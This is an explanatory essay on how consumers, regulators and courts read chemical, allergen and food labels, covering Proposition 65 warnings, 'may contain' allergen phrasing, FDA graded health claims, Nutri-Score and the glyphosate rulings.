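There are signs that chemical hazard labels don't reliably help consumers choose less hazardous products. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) describes a public consultation, begun in November 2021, in which 53 people and groups answered on behalf of consumers. Of these, 39 thought that labels informed them at least to some extent about a product's dangers, but 42 said that labels did not, or did not always, help them choose a less hazardous one. The respondents chose to take part,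 so the proportions are weak evidence about the wider public, but they are consistent with a system that names hazards without comparing risks.

*Safety information on household products* (2016), from the detergent industry group A.I.S.E., summarises interviews with 30 buyers of cleaning products in Brussels, Madrid and Warsaw. The buyers saw no "gradation" in the pictograms and had the impression that every product was equally hazardous. The corrosive warnings on washing-up liquid and laundry detergent surprised them. After studying the labels, some became afraid of products they used every day, and some thought it was time to switch to "natural" ones. Others, mostly in Poland, dismissed the warnings as legal formalities that exaggerated the danger.

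A.I.S.E. is the European detergent industry's trade association, and its members sell the products that carry these warnings. It has also lobbied the Commission for simpler and digital labels, according to its own submission, so the finding serves its interests. Thirty interviews can't show how common each reaction is, and the interviewers made people concentrate on labels that most of them rarely read. But the interviewees were right that the pictograms alone don't rank products by risk.

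### When California requires a warning

The Proposition 65 list has about 900 chemicals and covers reproductive harm as well as cancer. A business must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to one of them. Unlike CLP, the law takes exposure into account. A business doesn't have to warn people if the exposure is low enough, and for cancer the usual limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the disease over 70 years of exposure, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

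A Proposition 65 warning should mean that someone's exposure may exceed the law's limit. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade body, calls the law "hazard based", as The Spokesman-Review reported in 2025. That is wrong about what triggers a warning, but it reasonably describes what a shopper can learn from the label, because the wording is the same however far the exposure exceeds the limit. An exposure that gave cancer to one person in 100, roughly the estimate for eating an extra 50 g of processed meat a day, would be 1,000 times the limit but would carry the same warning as one just above it.

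Trace exposures below the limit often carry the warning too. Each business decides whether to warn and doesn't have to explain its decision to the state, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that runs the scheme. Private citizens and their lawyers can sue a business that fails to warn, and by 2020 they had filed more than 30,000 notices of violation (Los Angeles Times, 2020). A warning costs a company little even when it is unnecessary, and leaving it off may lead to a lawsuit.

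The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Warning Labels Based on California's Proposition 65* notes that the label need not show how much of a chemical a product contains or how a person might come into contact with it. It adds that some companies put the warning only on products they send to California, though the same product contains the same chemicals everywhere. A shopper in another state who assumes the unlabelled version is safer will be wrong.

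### Two attempts to fix the wording

For about thirty years the standard Proposition 65 warning said that a product "contains chemicals known to the State of California to cause cancer". The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment thought this too vague to be useful. It proposed a version that named at least one chemical, stated that the product "can expose you" to it, gave the address of a state website and added a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark.

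In August 2015, a team from the University of California, Davis, tested the proposed new warnings on 1,527 people waiting in 19 offices of the Department of Motor Vehicles. The sample was similar to the state's population, and people could answer in English or Spanish. They saw the old and new warnings side by side, in random order, for one of eight topics, such as parking garages, furniture and fast food. More than 75% found the new warning more helpful, according to UC Davis Extension's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015), and 66% preferred warnings that named chemicals to warnings that didn't. People most often said that the names helped them make an informed choice, and few said that the names scared or confused them.

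The survey judged warnings by whether people found them helpful. It didn't ask what people thought the warnings meant or how likely they thought harm was. Familiarity with chemicals such as lead and mercury didn't affect whether people wanted the names, so some may have found a name helpful without understanding the risk any better.

The new wording took effect on 30 August 2018. Businesses had complained that the text wouldn't fit on small products, so OEHHA also allowed a short form that could consist of "WARNING: Cancer" and the web address, without naming a chemical. Companies then put it on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves. OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) describes them using it as protection against lawsuits. Between January 2019 and March 2023 the agency wrote to 40 businesses, 33 of which used the short form, to ask about the exposure behind their warnings.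 Most did not identify an exposure likely to need a warning. A pet bed company told a customer who called that nothing in the bed could cause cancer and, wrongly, that it had to put the warning on everything.

OEHHA has since required the short form to name a chemical, as in "Cancer risk from exposure to" lead. Products made or labelled from 1 January 2028 must use the new version, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's guide *Changes to California Proposition 65 Short-Form Warnings* (2026). The agency expects that having to name a chemical will lead companies to check whether their products contain one, and that some will find they need no warning.

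This may well reduce needless warnings, since it gives companies a reason to check whether a warning is needed. It helps people reading the label less, because they still won't know how large the exposure is. The new phrase could even make them more likely to misread the label as a statement of odds, because it adds the word "risk" without showing how large the risk is.

### Alarm and indifference

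Warnings like these can fail by frightening people about small risks or by becoming so common that people stop noticing them.

The evidence that these warnings alarm people comes mostly from experiments. Four studies published in the *Journal of Consumer Affairs* in December 2025 found that a Proposition 65 warning lowered people's opinions of both the product and the shop that sold it. The effect varied with the type of product and where people lived. Thinking less of a product because of a cancer warning isn't necessarily a mistake, because the label doesn't indicate that the risk is small. Steptoe, a law firm that disputes the warnings' accuracy, argues that consumers will conclude that using the product will give them cancer, but the studies measured opinions of products and shops, not whether people drew that conclusion.

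In *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic*, Suffill, Vaupotič and colleagues (2026) showed 328 people a fictitious toothpaste or household cleaner, first unlabelled and then with warnings that it contained chemicals that were toxic, persistent (slow to break down), mobile (able to travel far in water) or some combination. Concern about using the unlabelled product was about 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. For the cleaner, the "toxic" warning raised concern by about 2.2 points and the "persistent" warning by about 2.0. A chemical that breaks down slowly isn't necessarily poisonous, so people seem to have read a technical property as a personal danger.

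Everyone in the experiment saw the unlabelled product first and then seven labelled versions, which probably made the labels stand out more than they would in a shop. Still, the result fits what psychologists call intuitive toxicology, which includes the belief that any contact with a toxic chemical is harmful, whatever the dose. People who believe this would be alarmed by a trace exposure even if they knew how small it was.

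The evidence of indifference is weaker. A shop worker wrote to OEHHA in 2023 that customers were either "numb" to the labels or frustrated that nobody could tell them more. The Polish interviewees who shrugged off detergent warnings are another sign of indifference. The Cato Institute article argues that frequent and confusing warnings are unlikely to help people make better decisions. None of these sources measures whether people pay less attention as warnings become more common.

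There is a good argument for expecting it, however, because a warning on everything carries hardly any information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 kettles in 100 expose their users to a harmful amount of some chemical and that all 5 carry a warning. If 5% of the 95 harmless kettles also carry one, a kettle with a warning has about an even chance of being harmful. If 80% of the harmless ones do, the chance falls to about 6%, barely above the 5% for any kettle. A customer who ignored the label in the second case would lose very little, unless a product with a serious exposure carried the same words.

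Alarm at warnings and indifference to them need different remedies, because reducing one may increase the other. Removing needless warnings should make people take the rest more seriously, but it could also increase alarm about small risks that still require a warning. Reassuring people that most labelled products are safe might calm those who worry, but it might also give everyone else another reason to ignore the labels.

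### Labels that change the product

Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, argue that much of Proposition 65's benefit doesn't depend on consumers' choices. Companies reformulate products to avoid the warning, and buyers further along the supply chain use the law's list of chemicals to demand information from reluctant suppliers. The law has also prompted direct restrictions, for example on toxic metals in jewellery, and other regulators have used its list as a starting point for their own schemes. On this view, a label that shoppers misunderstand or ignore can still reduce their exposure to toxic chemicals.

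Polsky formerly litigated Proposition 65 cases for the state, and she and Schwarzman call their account "intentionally lopsided" because it sets out the law's merits without weighing its faults. In later work with them, Jennifer Ohayon of the Silent Spring Institute, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63% said it also led them to reformulate goods they sold outside California. The interviews cover only people who agreed to talk, and they don't show how much exposure fell.

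Another study from the same project found that levels of most listed chemicals in people's bodies fell after listing, both in California and nationwide, and that Californians had lower levels on average, according to The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025). Companies may have caused the nationwide fall by changing their products everywhere, but federal rules or changing tastes could also explain it.

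Legal pressure does not always change the product, either. The *Los Angeles Times* describes a $100,000 settlement over lead in salsa that neither eliminated the lead nor produced a printed warning. A company that does remove a listed chemical may replace it with a poorly studied one, so the product would lose its warning without necessarily becoming safer.

Polsky and Schwarzman's argument is a good reason not to judge a label only by how well shoppers understand it. But shoppers' understanding still matters, because Ohayon found that companies reformulated mainly out of reluctance to put a cancer warning on their products, which makes sense only if they expect the warning to put customers off. If shoppers completely ignored the warnings, companies would still face the threat of lawsuits but would have less reason to avoid the label. If shoppers understood that many of the risks were tiny,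 companies would have less reason to remove trace amounts of chemicals. Some of the alarm that misleads shoppers may therefore help keep chemicals out of the products they buy.

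## What do food warnings and grades show about wording, letter grades and missing labels?

Companies put almost the same Proposition 65 warning on products with very different exposures. For allergen warnings on food, by contrast, manufacturers choose between many phrases, and allergic shoppers treat some as safer than others, although tests of the food provide little evidence for this.

### "May contain" and "made in a facility"

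The United States and Canada require a label when a major allergen, such as peanut or milk, is an intended ingredient. Neither country requires a warning about an allergen that might get in by accident, for example from shared equipment, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Companies add these warnings voluntarily and word them as they like.

An American patients' group, the Food Allergy & Anaphylaxis Network, surveyed more than 600 parents of children with food allergies about such warnings. CBS News' *Food Labels Confuse Allergy Sufferers* reports that 85% of the parents said they avoided every food with such a warning in 2003, but only 75% did in 2006. The wording also made a large difference, as "may contain peanuts" put off 88% of them and "packaged in a facility that processes peanuts" put off 64%.

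For the same study, Steve Taylor, a food scientist at the University of Nebraska, tested 179 products with various peanut warnings and found peanut in about 7%. He found it in 2 of the 51 foods labelled "may contain" and 7 of the 68 labelled "made in the same facility". With numbers this small, the gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that foods with the milder phrase contain peanut more often. The results also don't support the parents who treated the milder phrase as safer.

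Shoppers elsewhere drew similar distinctions. In the American and Canadian survey that Medical Xpress describes, 11% of respondents bought foods labelled "may contain", while 40% bought foods "manufactured in a facility that also processes" the allergen. *Characteristics and purchasing behaviours of food-allergic consumers* cites a survey of parents at a specialist allergy clinic in the UK, in which more than 80% avoided products that "may contain nuts" but only about 60% avoided those that "may contain traces of nuts". The word "traces" seems to have reassured about a fifth of the parents. Allergic Living's *Study of Advisories* (2013) points out that "trace" has no standard definition, so the amount may be larger than a reader imagines.

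None of these phrases conveys the odds. Taylor compared eating such foods to Russian roulette with a gun that has 100 chambers and one bullet. At those odds, someone who ate one of these products every week would have about a 40% chance of eating a dangerous one within a year, if each product's risk were independent. A single purchase is unlikely to do harm, but regularly ignoring the warnings is a bad idea for anyone with a severe allergy.

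Canada's regulators recommend a single phrase, "May contain" followed by the name of the allergen. This removes the false distinctions, but readers still have to guess what the phrase means. *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling* (Graham, Waserman and colleagues, 2025) reports answers given in December 2021 by 1,080 Canadians who had a food allergy or a child with one. About half (49%) took such a warning to mean that a low level of the allergen might or might not be in the product, and 34% thought that the allergen was absent or unlikely to be there. If Taylor's peanut results hold more widely, the 34% were about right.

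People's purchases depended on who they were as well as on what they read. Among respondents from a general consumer panel, 80% had bought a product with such a warning, compared with 43% of those registered with the charity Food Allergy Canada. The charity's members are presumably better informed, but they may also have worse allergies.

### Tying the warning to an amount

Food companies, scientists and United Nations agencies are discussing a way to give the phrase a fixed meaning. Researchers can estimate the dose of an allergen that would trigger a reaction in 1% or 5% of allergic people. A company would then print a warning only if its product might contain more than the chosen dose, so the warning would reflect risk as well as hazard. For peanut, the 5% dose would cause an estimated 2.3 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe reaction that can kill, for every 1,000 times an allergic person is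 exposed to it.

In the Canadian survey, 83% of respondents wanted a standard approach based on risk. That would involve buying food containing a small amount of their allergen, which most were reluctant to do, even with an assurance that it was highly unlikely to cause a reaction in the vast majority of people. And 59% had never heard of an individual allergen threshold or didn't know what the term meant.

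Graham and colleagues also surveyed 63 allergists. Half thought the present warnings were not useful, and 58% agreed that companies should leave them off below the 5% dose, while 23% disagreed. Some mentioned that the most sensitive patients have the most to gain from strict labelling. A threshold can make labels more informative on average but leave these patients without a warning they need.

### A grade for the evidence

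Health claims on food raise a different wording problem, because shoppers must judge how sure scientists are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to allow a claim such as "calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis" only where qualified experts largely agreed on it. In 1999 a federal appeals court, in *Pearson v. Shalala*, faulted the agency for not considering whether a disclaimer could stop a claim with weaker evidence from misleading people. The FDA then sorted claims into four levels. Level A claims needed no disclaimer, while claims at levels B, C and D needed progressively stronger ones. Like IARC's groups, the levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

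Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, tested ways of showing these levels with 1,920 shoppers in malls in five American cities. The shoppers saw labels for orange juice, tuna, eggs or spaghetti sauce. Some labels had a disclaimer in words, such as "promising but not conclusive" for level B or "very limited and preliminary" for level D. Others had a school-style grade, either in a sentence or as a tick on a small report card. Shoppers then rated, from 1 to 7, how certain the science was.

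The worded disclaimers did little to show how strong the evidence was. Shoppers gave similar ratings whether the label called the evidence promising or very limited. A larger study by the International Food Information Council Foundation, which the food industry funds, asked people to rank the four wordings by certainty. Only 22% ranked them correctly, and a third put the weakest claim at the top, according to *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising. Random guessing would give the correct order about 4% of the time, so the words did convey a little.

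Letter grades succeeded where worded disclaimers had failed, as shoppers rated the science lower with each step from B to C to D. But shoppers were more certain of the science when the tuna claim carried a B or the egg claim carried a C than when the same claim had no disclaimer. The grades also did not significantly lower how much shoppers thought the food would benefit them.

### How a grade for the science became a grade for the food

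FDA followed up with a larger online experiment in 2007. *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, FDA's report on it, describes showing each of 7,440 adults one of 124 label versions. Participants rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5 and how likely the product was to reduce the risk of the disease in the claim. The table shows how the ratings for food differed from those for the same claim with no grade. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

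| Grade and claim | Change in rated evidence | Change in rated benefit of the food |
|---|---|---|
| A: soluble fibre and heart disease | +0.48 | +0.34* |
| A: plant stanols and sterols and heart disease | +0.09* | +0.33* |
| B: omega-3 and heart disease | −0.23* | +0.92 |
| C: olive oil fats and heart disease | −1.22 | +0.54 |
| D: green tea and breast cancer | −2.22 | −0.29* |
| D: green tea and prostate cancer | −2.58 | −0.47 |

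The C row is the odd one. People who saw a C understood that the evidence was weaker, and their rating of it dropped by more than a point. Yet they thought the food more likely to protect them than people who saw no grade did. One possible reason is that a C at school is still a pass. Another is that a grading scheme on the packet may suggest that an official has examined the food. Wendy Reinhardt Kapsak told an FDA public meeting in November 2005 that people in the industry foundation's focus groups had great trust in FDA and felt that it wouldn't allow certain claims on labels. If the second reason is right, some shoppers made the approval misreading and took a low grade for the science as an endorsement of the food.

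Derby and Levy suspected instead that shoppers see health claims as marketing, so a mild caveat makes the manufacturer seem balanced and the claim more believable. Their experiment was not designed to test this idea, but the idea would explain why neither words nor grades dampened enthusiasm for the product.

A low grade could also make a food less appealing. Kapsak's focus groups preferred a product with no health claim to an otherwise identical one with a claim graded D. Neal Hooker and Ratapol Teratanavat of Ohio State University showed students a fictitious soy cracker, with or without a report card, and asked them to write down their thoughts. The card helped the students tell a strong claim from a weak one. But their paper, *Dissecting qualified health claims*, concludes that people used the card to judge the overall quality of the product instead of the evidence behind the claim.

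FTC staff were less convinced that this happens. In the industry foundation's charts, they found no significant difference in ratings of quality or safety between products with graded claims and products that only stated their nutrient content. That is a fair objection to the foundation's data, but the 2007 experiment gives more support to the worry. A D grade lowered the rated quality of a food by nearly half a point compared with a label that made no claim, and an A raised the rated quality of dietary supplements by 0.58 or 0.95. The worded disclaimer on green tea and prostate cancer also lowered the rated quality of the food, by about 0.75.

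FDA had anticipated this problem, so some participants saw an extra sentence stating that the rating was "not a grade for the product's quality, safety, or overall healthfulness". The sentence made no significant difference to any of the ratings participants gave. Similarly, in the press-release experiments on mobile phones, explaining what IARC had assessed did not change how risky people thought phones were. This suggests that footnotes about scope may not prevent people from misreading letter grades, including the grades that outside raters now give AI companies.

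### What the grades and wording got right

Grades were still the best scheme for showing distinct levels of evidence. In the 2007 experiment, people distinguished all four levels for dietary supplements. Grades also made people less likely to think that a food would prevent diseases the claim hadn't mentioned, a common mistake. But FDA concluded that no scheme was entirely effective, mainly because none reliably helped people tell the best-supported claims from those one level down.

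Better wording can work as well. FTC staff wrote advertisements for an imaginary vitamin supplement and asked people how sure scientists were that it reduced the risk of cancer.

- When the text called the benefit proven and "a fact", 58% of readers thought scientists were sure.
- When the evidence looked "promising" but needed longer research, the figure was 22%.
- When it was "too early to tell" and some studies had found no protection, it was 10%.
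- When a boxed notice warned that most studies had failed to find a benefit, it was 5%.

These texts were more explicit than FDA's adjectives but much longer, so they fit more easily in a magazine than on a food label. A large minority of readers still misunderstood them, which average ratings can hide even when they fall in the right order. On a later seven-point scale, a third of those who saw the boxed notice rated the certainty of the science above the midpoint. FDA's letter grades had the same weakness, as 40% of shoppers who read that the evidence on spaghetti sauce and cancer earned a D scored its certainty at 5 or more out of 7.

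FDA allowed worded claims on the market in the meantime. By the time GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, published *Food Labeling*, 12 of these claims were on food, and GAO found that consumers had trouble understanding the science behind them.

### When there is no label

The odd result for B grades in Derby and Levy's experiment arose partly because the claims with the strongest evidence carried no grade. FDA's rules asked for a disclaimer only on weaker claims. Shoppers, unlike experts, had no way to know that an ungraded claim had met the highest standard, and they rated the certainty of ungraded claims at only 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7 on average. In the industry foundation's study, people rated the ungraded top-level claim about as highly as one graded C, so a claim graded B looked better than the ungraded one.

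Printing an A on the strongest claims only partly fixed the problem in 2007. It significantly raised people's ratings of the evidence for one of the two top-level claims on food, but ratings for the other stayed about the same.

Missing allergen warnings can mislead in the more dangerous direction, by making a product seem safe. Almost half the respondents in the American and Canadian survey thought the law required warnings about accidental contamination, which would give them good reason to trust a packet without one. In fact a company may have chosen not to print a warning, and Graham and colleagues note that researchers have found enough of an allergen in some unlabelled products to trigger reactions in a significant share of allergic people. In their survey, 45% thought a product without a warning could be unsafe, so many allergic Canadians have learned not to assume that such products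 are safe. A Pennsylvania mother quoted by CBS News had the same doubt after finding a new peanut warning on chocolate chips she had always bought, because she couldn't tell whether the factory had changed or only the packet.

### Black octagons and coloured letters

The meaning of a missing nutrition label on the front of a packet depends on the rules. Since 2016, Chile has required a black octagon with the words "high in" on packaged foods that exceed set limits for sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Mexico adopted a similar system in 2020. France introduced Nutri-Score in 2017, and several other European countries now use it. It grades foods from a green A to a red E, weighing sugar, salt, saturated fat and energy against fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables, mostly per 100 grams. Companies in the European Union can choose whether to print it.

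Where warnings are compulsory, a food without one is either under the limits or exempt, but people are wrong to conclude that it is healthy. Chile's limits apply only to foods with added sugar, salt or fat, so pure fruit juice has no warning even though it can contain about as much sugar as a soft drink. Chile also tightened the limits in stages, so a biscuit could gain a warning with no change to its recipe.

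A missing Nutri-Score is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 breakfast cereals would earn an A or a B, and that companies print the score on 30 of those 40 but on only 15 of the other 60. Of the 55 cereals with no score, 10 would earn an A or a B, or 18%, compared with 40% of all cereals, so a shopper would be right to be suspicious of a missing score. But if one large manufacturer rejected the scheme and left the score off everything it made, the same suspicion would be unfair to its better products. Voluntary labelling schemes for AI products will raise the same question of whether a missing label suggests a worse product.

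*Parents' subjective understanding, use, reasons for non-use and perceived effectiveness*, a study of German parents, cites a recent survey in which 32% of German consumers complained that Nutri-Score wasn't on all products, which makes comparison harder. In the same survey, 79% thought it would make sense to require the score on all processed foods. About a third of the parents who didn't use the score said it wasn't useful to them, which the researchers think may be partly because so many products don't carry it.

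Nutri-Score helps people rank similar foods when it is present. In *Comparison of appropriateness of Nutri-Score and other front-of-pack nutrition labels*, 814 Moroccans ranked three yoghurts, three packets of biscuits and three kinds of cold cuts by nutritional quality, first without labels and then with one of five labels chosen at random. Nutri-Score improved their rankings most. The odds of an improvement were about two and a half times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4) with Nutri-Score as with Reference Intakes, a label that lists amounts of each nutrient. Nutri-Score also seemed to help most in *Online Consumer Survey Comparing Different Front-of-Pack Labels in Greece*, where 1,278 participants did a similar ranking task.

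Both studies included a warning symbol among the five labels, but the ranking task favoured a graded score. An octagon marks foods that exceed a limit, so three sugary biscuits may all carry the same one. It doesn't help people rank the biscuits, though it may persuade someone not to buy any. The participants also compared foods of the same type, as Nutri-Score's designers intended. The score works badly for comparing the D on a cheese with the B on a frozen pizza, because it is calculated per 100 grams and people eat much more than that of pizza at a sitting and much less of cheese. Asking participants to rank three yoghurts can't show how often shoppers make such comparisons.

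A label that helps people rank foods correctly may also do little to change what they buy. In 2021 the economist Pierre Dubois and his colleagues published a trial of four labels in 60 French supermarkets. Nutri-Score, the most effective, raised purchases of foods in the healthiest third of their category by 14%, had no effect on purchases of the rest, and improved the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by 2.5%. On average, the effects of the four labels were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

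Chilean households bought fewer sugary drinks after the octagonal warning labels appeared. The same law restricted advertising to children and banned the sale of labelled products in schools, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone. Chile's limits also gave manufacturers a definite amount to aim for, and some cut sugar or salt to get under them, much as companies reformulated products to avoid a Proposition 65 warning.

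## How have lawmakers, regulators and courts misread or reused hazard categories?

Food companies cut sugar to get under Chile's limits because officials had decided what would trigger a warning. Officials often base such triggers on categories that scientists drew up for another purpose. A legislator who writes IARC's groups into a law may believe that they show how likely people are to get cancer, which is the odds misreading. Another legislator may know that the groups grade evidence, and decide that good evidence of a hazard is reason enough to act before anyone has measured the risk. That precaution may or may not be wise, but it involves no misunderstanding.

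A legislator who misread a hazard category and one who knowingly reused it would both write a law containing the category, so the text alone rarely shows which happened. How officials use the category is a better clue. If they use it to start a process in which a later step deals with exposure, they probably understood it. If they cite it to show how many people will fall ill, they have misread it.

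### California's automatic list

Two environmental groups designed Proposition 65 because they thought regulators had failed to protect people from toxic chemicals, and voters passed it by 63% to 37%, according to Phipps, Allen and Caswell (1989), in *The Political Economics of California's Proposition 65*. IARC is one of the authoritative bodies whose findings can put a chemical on the state's list, but its findings can also get there more directly through the state's Labor Code. According to *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter, OEHHA must list any chemical in IARC's Group 1, and any in Groups 2A or 2B with sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. OEHHA makes no scientific judgement of its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, called this role "ministerial"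 in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023).

The wording of a hazard category can get stronger when a regulator reuses it. IARC judged diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient of shampoos and lotions, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". California listed it in June 2012 as a chemical "known to the state to cause cancer". Arnold & Porter note that no state or federal agency had independently linked DEA to cancer in people.

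The drafters of California's Proposition 65 don't seem to have misread IARC's groups. They exempted exposures that pose no significant risk, so the law does consider exposure, but only after a chemical is listed, and the business must prove that the exemption applies. Phipps and colleagues report that the drafters said the warnings were meant to make industry stop using the listed chemicals. A hazard category is enough for that purpose. The state at first listed only chemicals that had caused cancer in people, but a California appeals court ruled that the law also covered those known to cause it only in animals.

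An automatic trigger takes no account of new kinds of exposure. OEHHA listed acrylamide in 1990, when people knew it as an industrial chemical used in plastics and grout. In 2002, researchers discovered that it forms in potatoes, grain products and coffee during frying, roasting and baking. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *California Chamber of Commerce v. Rob Bonta* (2025) recounts that OEHHA considered exempting chemicals that form in cooking, and acknowledged that warnings might drive people away from foods they needed for a balanced diet and make them tired of warnings in general. It never adopted the exemption, so the 1990 listing came to apply to food as well.

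### What judges think an ordinary reader understands

Under the First Amendment, governments in the US can fairly easily make a business print information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". To require any other message, they must show that it directly advances a substantial public interest and is no broader than necessary. Companies that objected to Proposition 65 warnings therefore asked judges to decide what the warnings mean to a reader.

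Farm groups and Monsanto brought the first of these cases in 2017, over glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Judge William Shubb accepted that glyphosate was "known to the state to cause cancer" as the law defines that phrase, but found that the warning would be "misleading to the ordinary consumer" because IARC was the only agency to have reached that conclusion. In their summary of the appeal, court staff wrote that the word "known" has a complex legal meaning that consumers would not pick up from the label.

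California's attorney general proposed three other wordings, and the judge rejected each of them.

| Proposed wording | Judge's objection |
|---|---|
| Glyphosate is "listed as causing cancer" under California law | Essentially the same message as before |
| The same, plus IARC's hazard finding and a tentative contrary finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Suggests that the two sides have equal weight, or that more evidence points to cancer |
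| IARC's grades for the animal and human evidence, plus EPA's conclusion that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer | Still conveys that glyphosate is a known carcinogen |

The last version explains about as much as would fit on a bottle. The experiments with IARC's press release on phones give the judge's doubts some support, since adding an explanation of hazard left perceived risk unchanged. In November 2023, the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling two to one. It also rejected a newer wording from OEHHA because it thought the wording still conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority had judged the warning's overall message without examining whether its statements were accurate. She would have sent the new wording back to the lower court.

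The Ninth Circuit majority clearly distinguished hazard from risk, holding that Proposition 65 exists "to inform consumers of risks, not hazards". But it noted that no agency, "including IARC", had concluded that glyphosate poses a cancer risk. IARC does not assess risk, so the lack of such a finding from IARC is not evidence either way, though the lack of one from EPA is much more informative. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the court's objection to warnings of "a potential 'risk' never confirmed by any regulatory body".

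The two sides in the acrylamide case, which a federal court decided in May 2025, disagreed about whether the amounts in food pose a cancer risk to people. IARC, EPA and the US National Toxicology Program all consider acrylamide a cancer hazard. IARC had called the evidence "inadequate" in people, "sufficient" in animals and "strong" on mechanisms. An epidemiologist for the California Chamber of Commerce reviewed 62 studies and found none showing that dietary acrylamide raises the risk of cancer. The state's expert, Gina Solomon, replied that rodents and people process the chemical in similar ways and that genetic analysis of human tumours suggests a large contribution from it. The court found the warnings "misleading and controversial". According to Mondaq's *Did I Read This Right*, the court thought that calling acrylamide a "probable" carcinogen implies a risk from eating the food.

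In August 2025, Judge Troy Nunley blocked the cancer warning for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in cosmetics. The warning signalled to consumers that these products increase the risk of cancer, according to Mondaq's *2025 Court Decisions That May Impact the Cosmetics and Personal Care Industries*. Nunley wrote that the key issue was "whether there is a scientific consensus" that the pigment causes cancer in people, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Cosmetics Industry Group Prevails in Cancer Warning Challenge* (2025). In June 2026, the attorney general agreed to a similar order for DEA in cosmetics without conceding that the warning was unconstitutional.

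The ordinary consumer in these rulings is a legal standard, so the rulings are weak evidence of what shoppers believe. The judges' test of scientific consensus is also poorly suited to correcting people who read a hazard label as a statement of odds, because consensus depends on how strong the evidence is, not how large the risk is. A warning about arsenic, which scientists accept as a carcinogen, would presumably pass the test even if the exposure were only just above the state's limit, and a reader could take it to mean a large risk.

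### Glyphosate outside California

IARC put glyphosate in Group 2A in March 2015, on limited evidence from people and sufficient evidence from animals. Regulators disagreed only partly for the reason people often give, that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk. EPA's "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is a judgement about hazard, and the agency has also found no risk to health from approved uses. It criticised IARC for considering only some of the available studies and for including tests on worms, fish and reptiles. Regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea also thought glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. OEHHA reached the same conclusion in two reviews of drinking water, but still had to list glyphosate in 2017.

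EU pesticide law has its own hazard rule, which generally bars an active ingredient that the EU classes as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless people's exposure would be negligible. In 2017 and again in 2022, the risk committee of ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen at all, so the rule did not bar it. The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017 and for ten in 2023. Because the EU considered hazard first, the renewals are not evidence that it preferred risk to hazard.

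Some governments moved to ban glyphosate. Austria's lower house voted for a ban in July 2019, though it never took effect, and Luxembourg's ban lasted until a court overturned it in 2023. The Austrian Social Democrats argued that the evidence of cancer was mounting and that parliament had a duty to act. Their argument was about the strength of evidence, so they read IARC's group correctly. Whether that justified a ban is a separate question, because most regulators disagreed with IARC about the evidence itself. Global demand for glyphosate has grown steadily, according to Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Delivers a Victory for Pesticide Companies*.

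American juries had to decide whether Roundup had caused a particular person's illness, which IARC's groups don't show. In August 2018, a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and the courts later cut this to about $20 million. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether any juror took "probably carcinogenic" to mean that Roundup had probably caused Johnson's cancer. Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversaw the federal Roundup cases, ruled in July 2018 that IARC's hazard assessment was too limited to prove the plaintiffs' case by itself, and that they needed experts who could go further. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, paid more than $10 billion in 2020 alone to settle claims.

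The US Supreme Court blocked the main claim in these lawsuits in June 2026. John Durnell had sued in Missouri, alleging that about 20 years of using Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains the Court's reasoning. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Manufacturers must use the label that EPA has approved, and the approved Roundup label had no cancer warning. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that a state jury could not require such a warning. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the relevant federal requirement was the law's ban on misleading labels and that Missouri's rule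 only repeated it.

The US Supreme Court's *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026) reversed the judgment for Durnell and sent the case back to Missouri. It decided who controls the label and made no finding that glyphosate is safe. Treating the ruling as proof of safety would be an example of the approval misreading. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which backed Monsanto, comes close to this in its *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), which calls Durnell's earlier win "a scientific as well as a legal travesty". The Court's opinion mentions that many regulators agree with EPA, but EPA's approval does not settle the scientific question either. In 2022, a Ninth Circuit panel set aside part of EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate after reviewing whether the evidence supported it.

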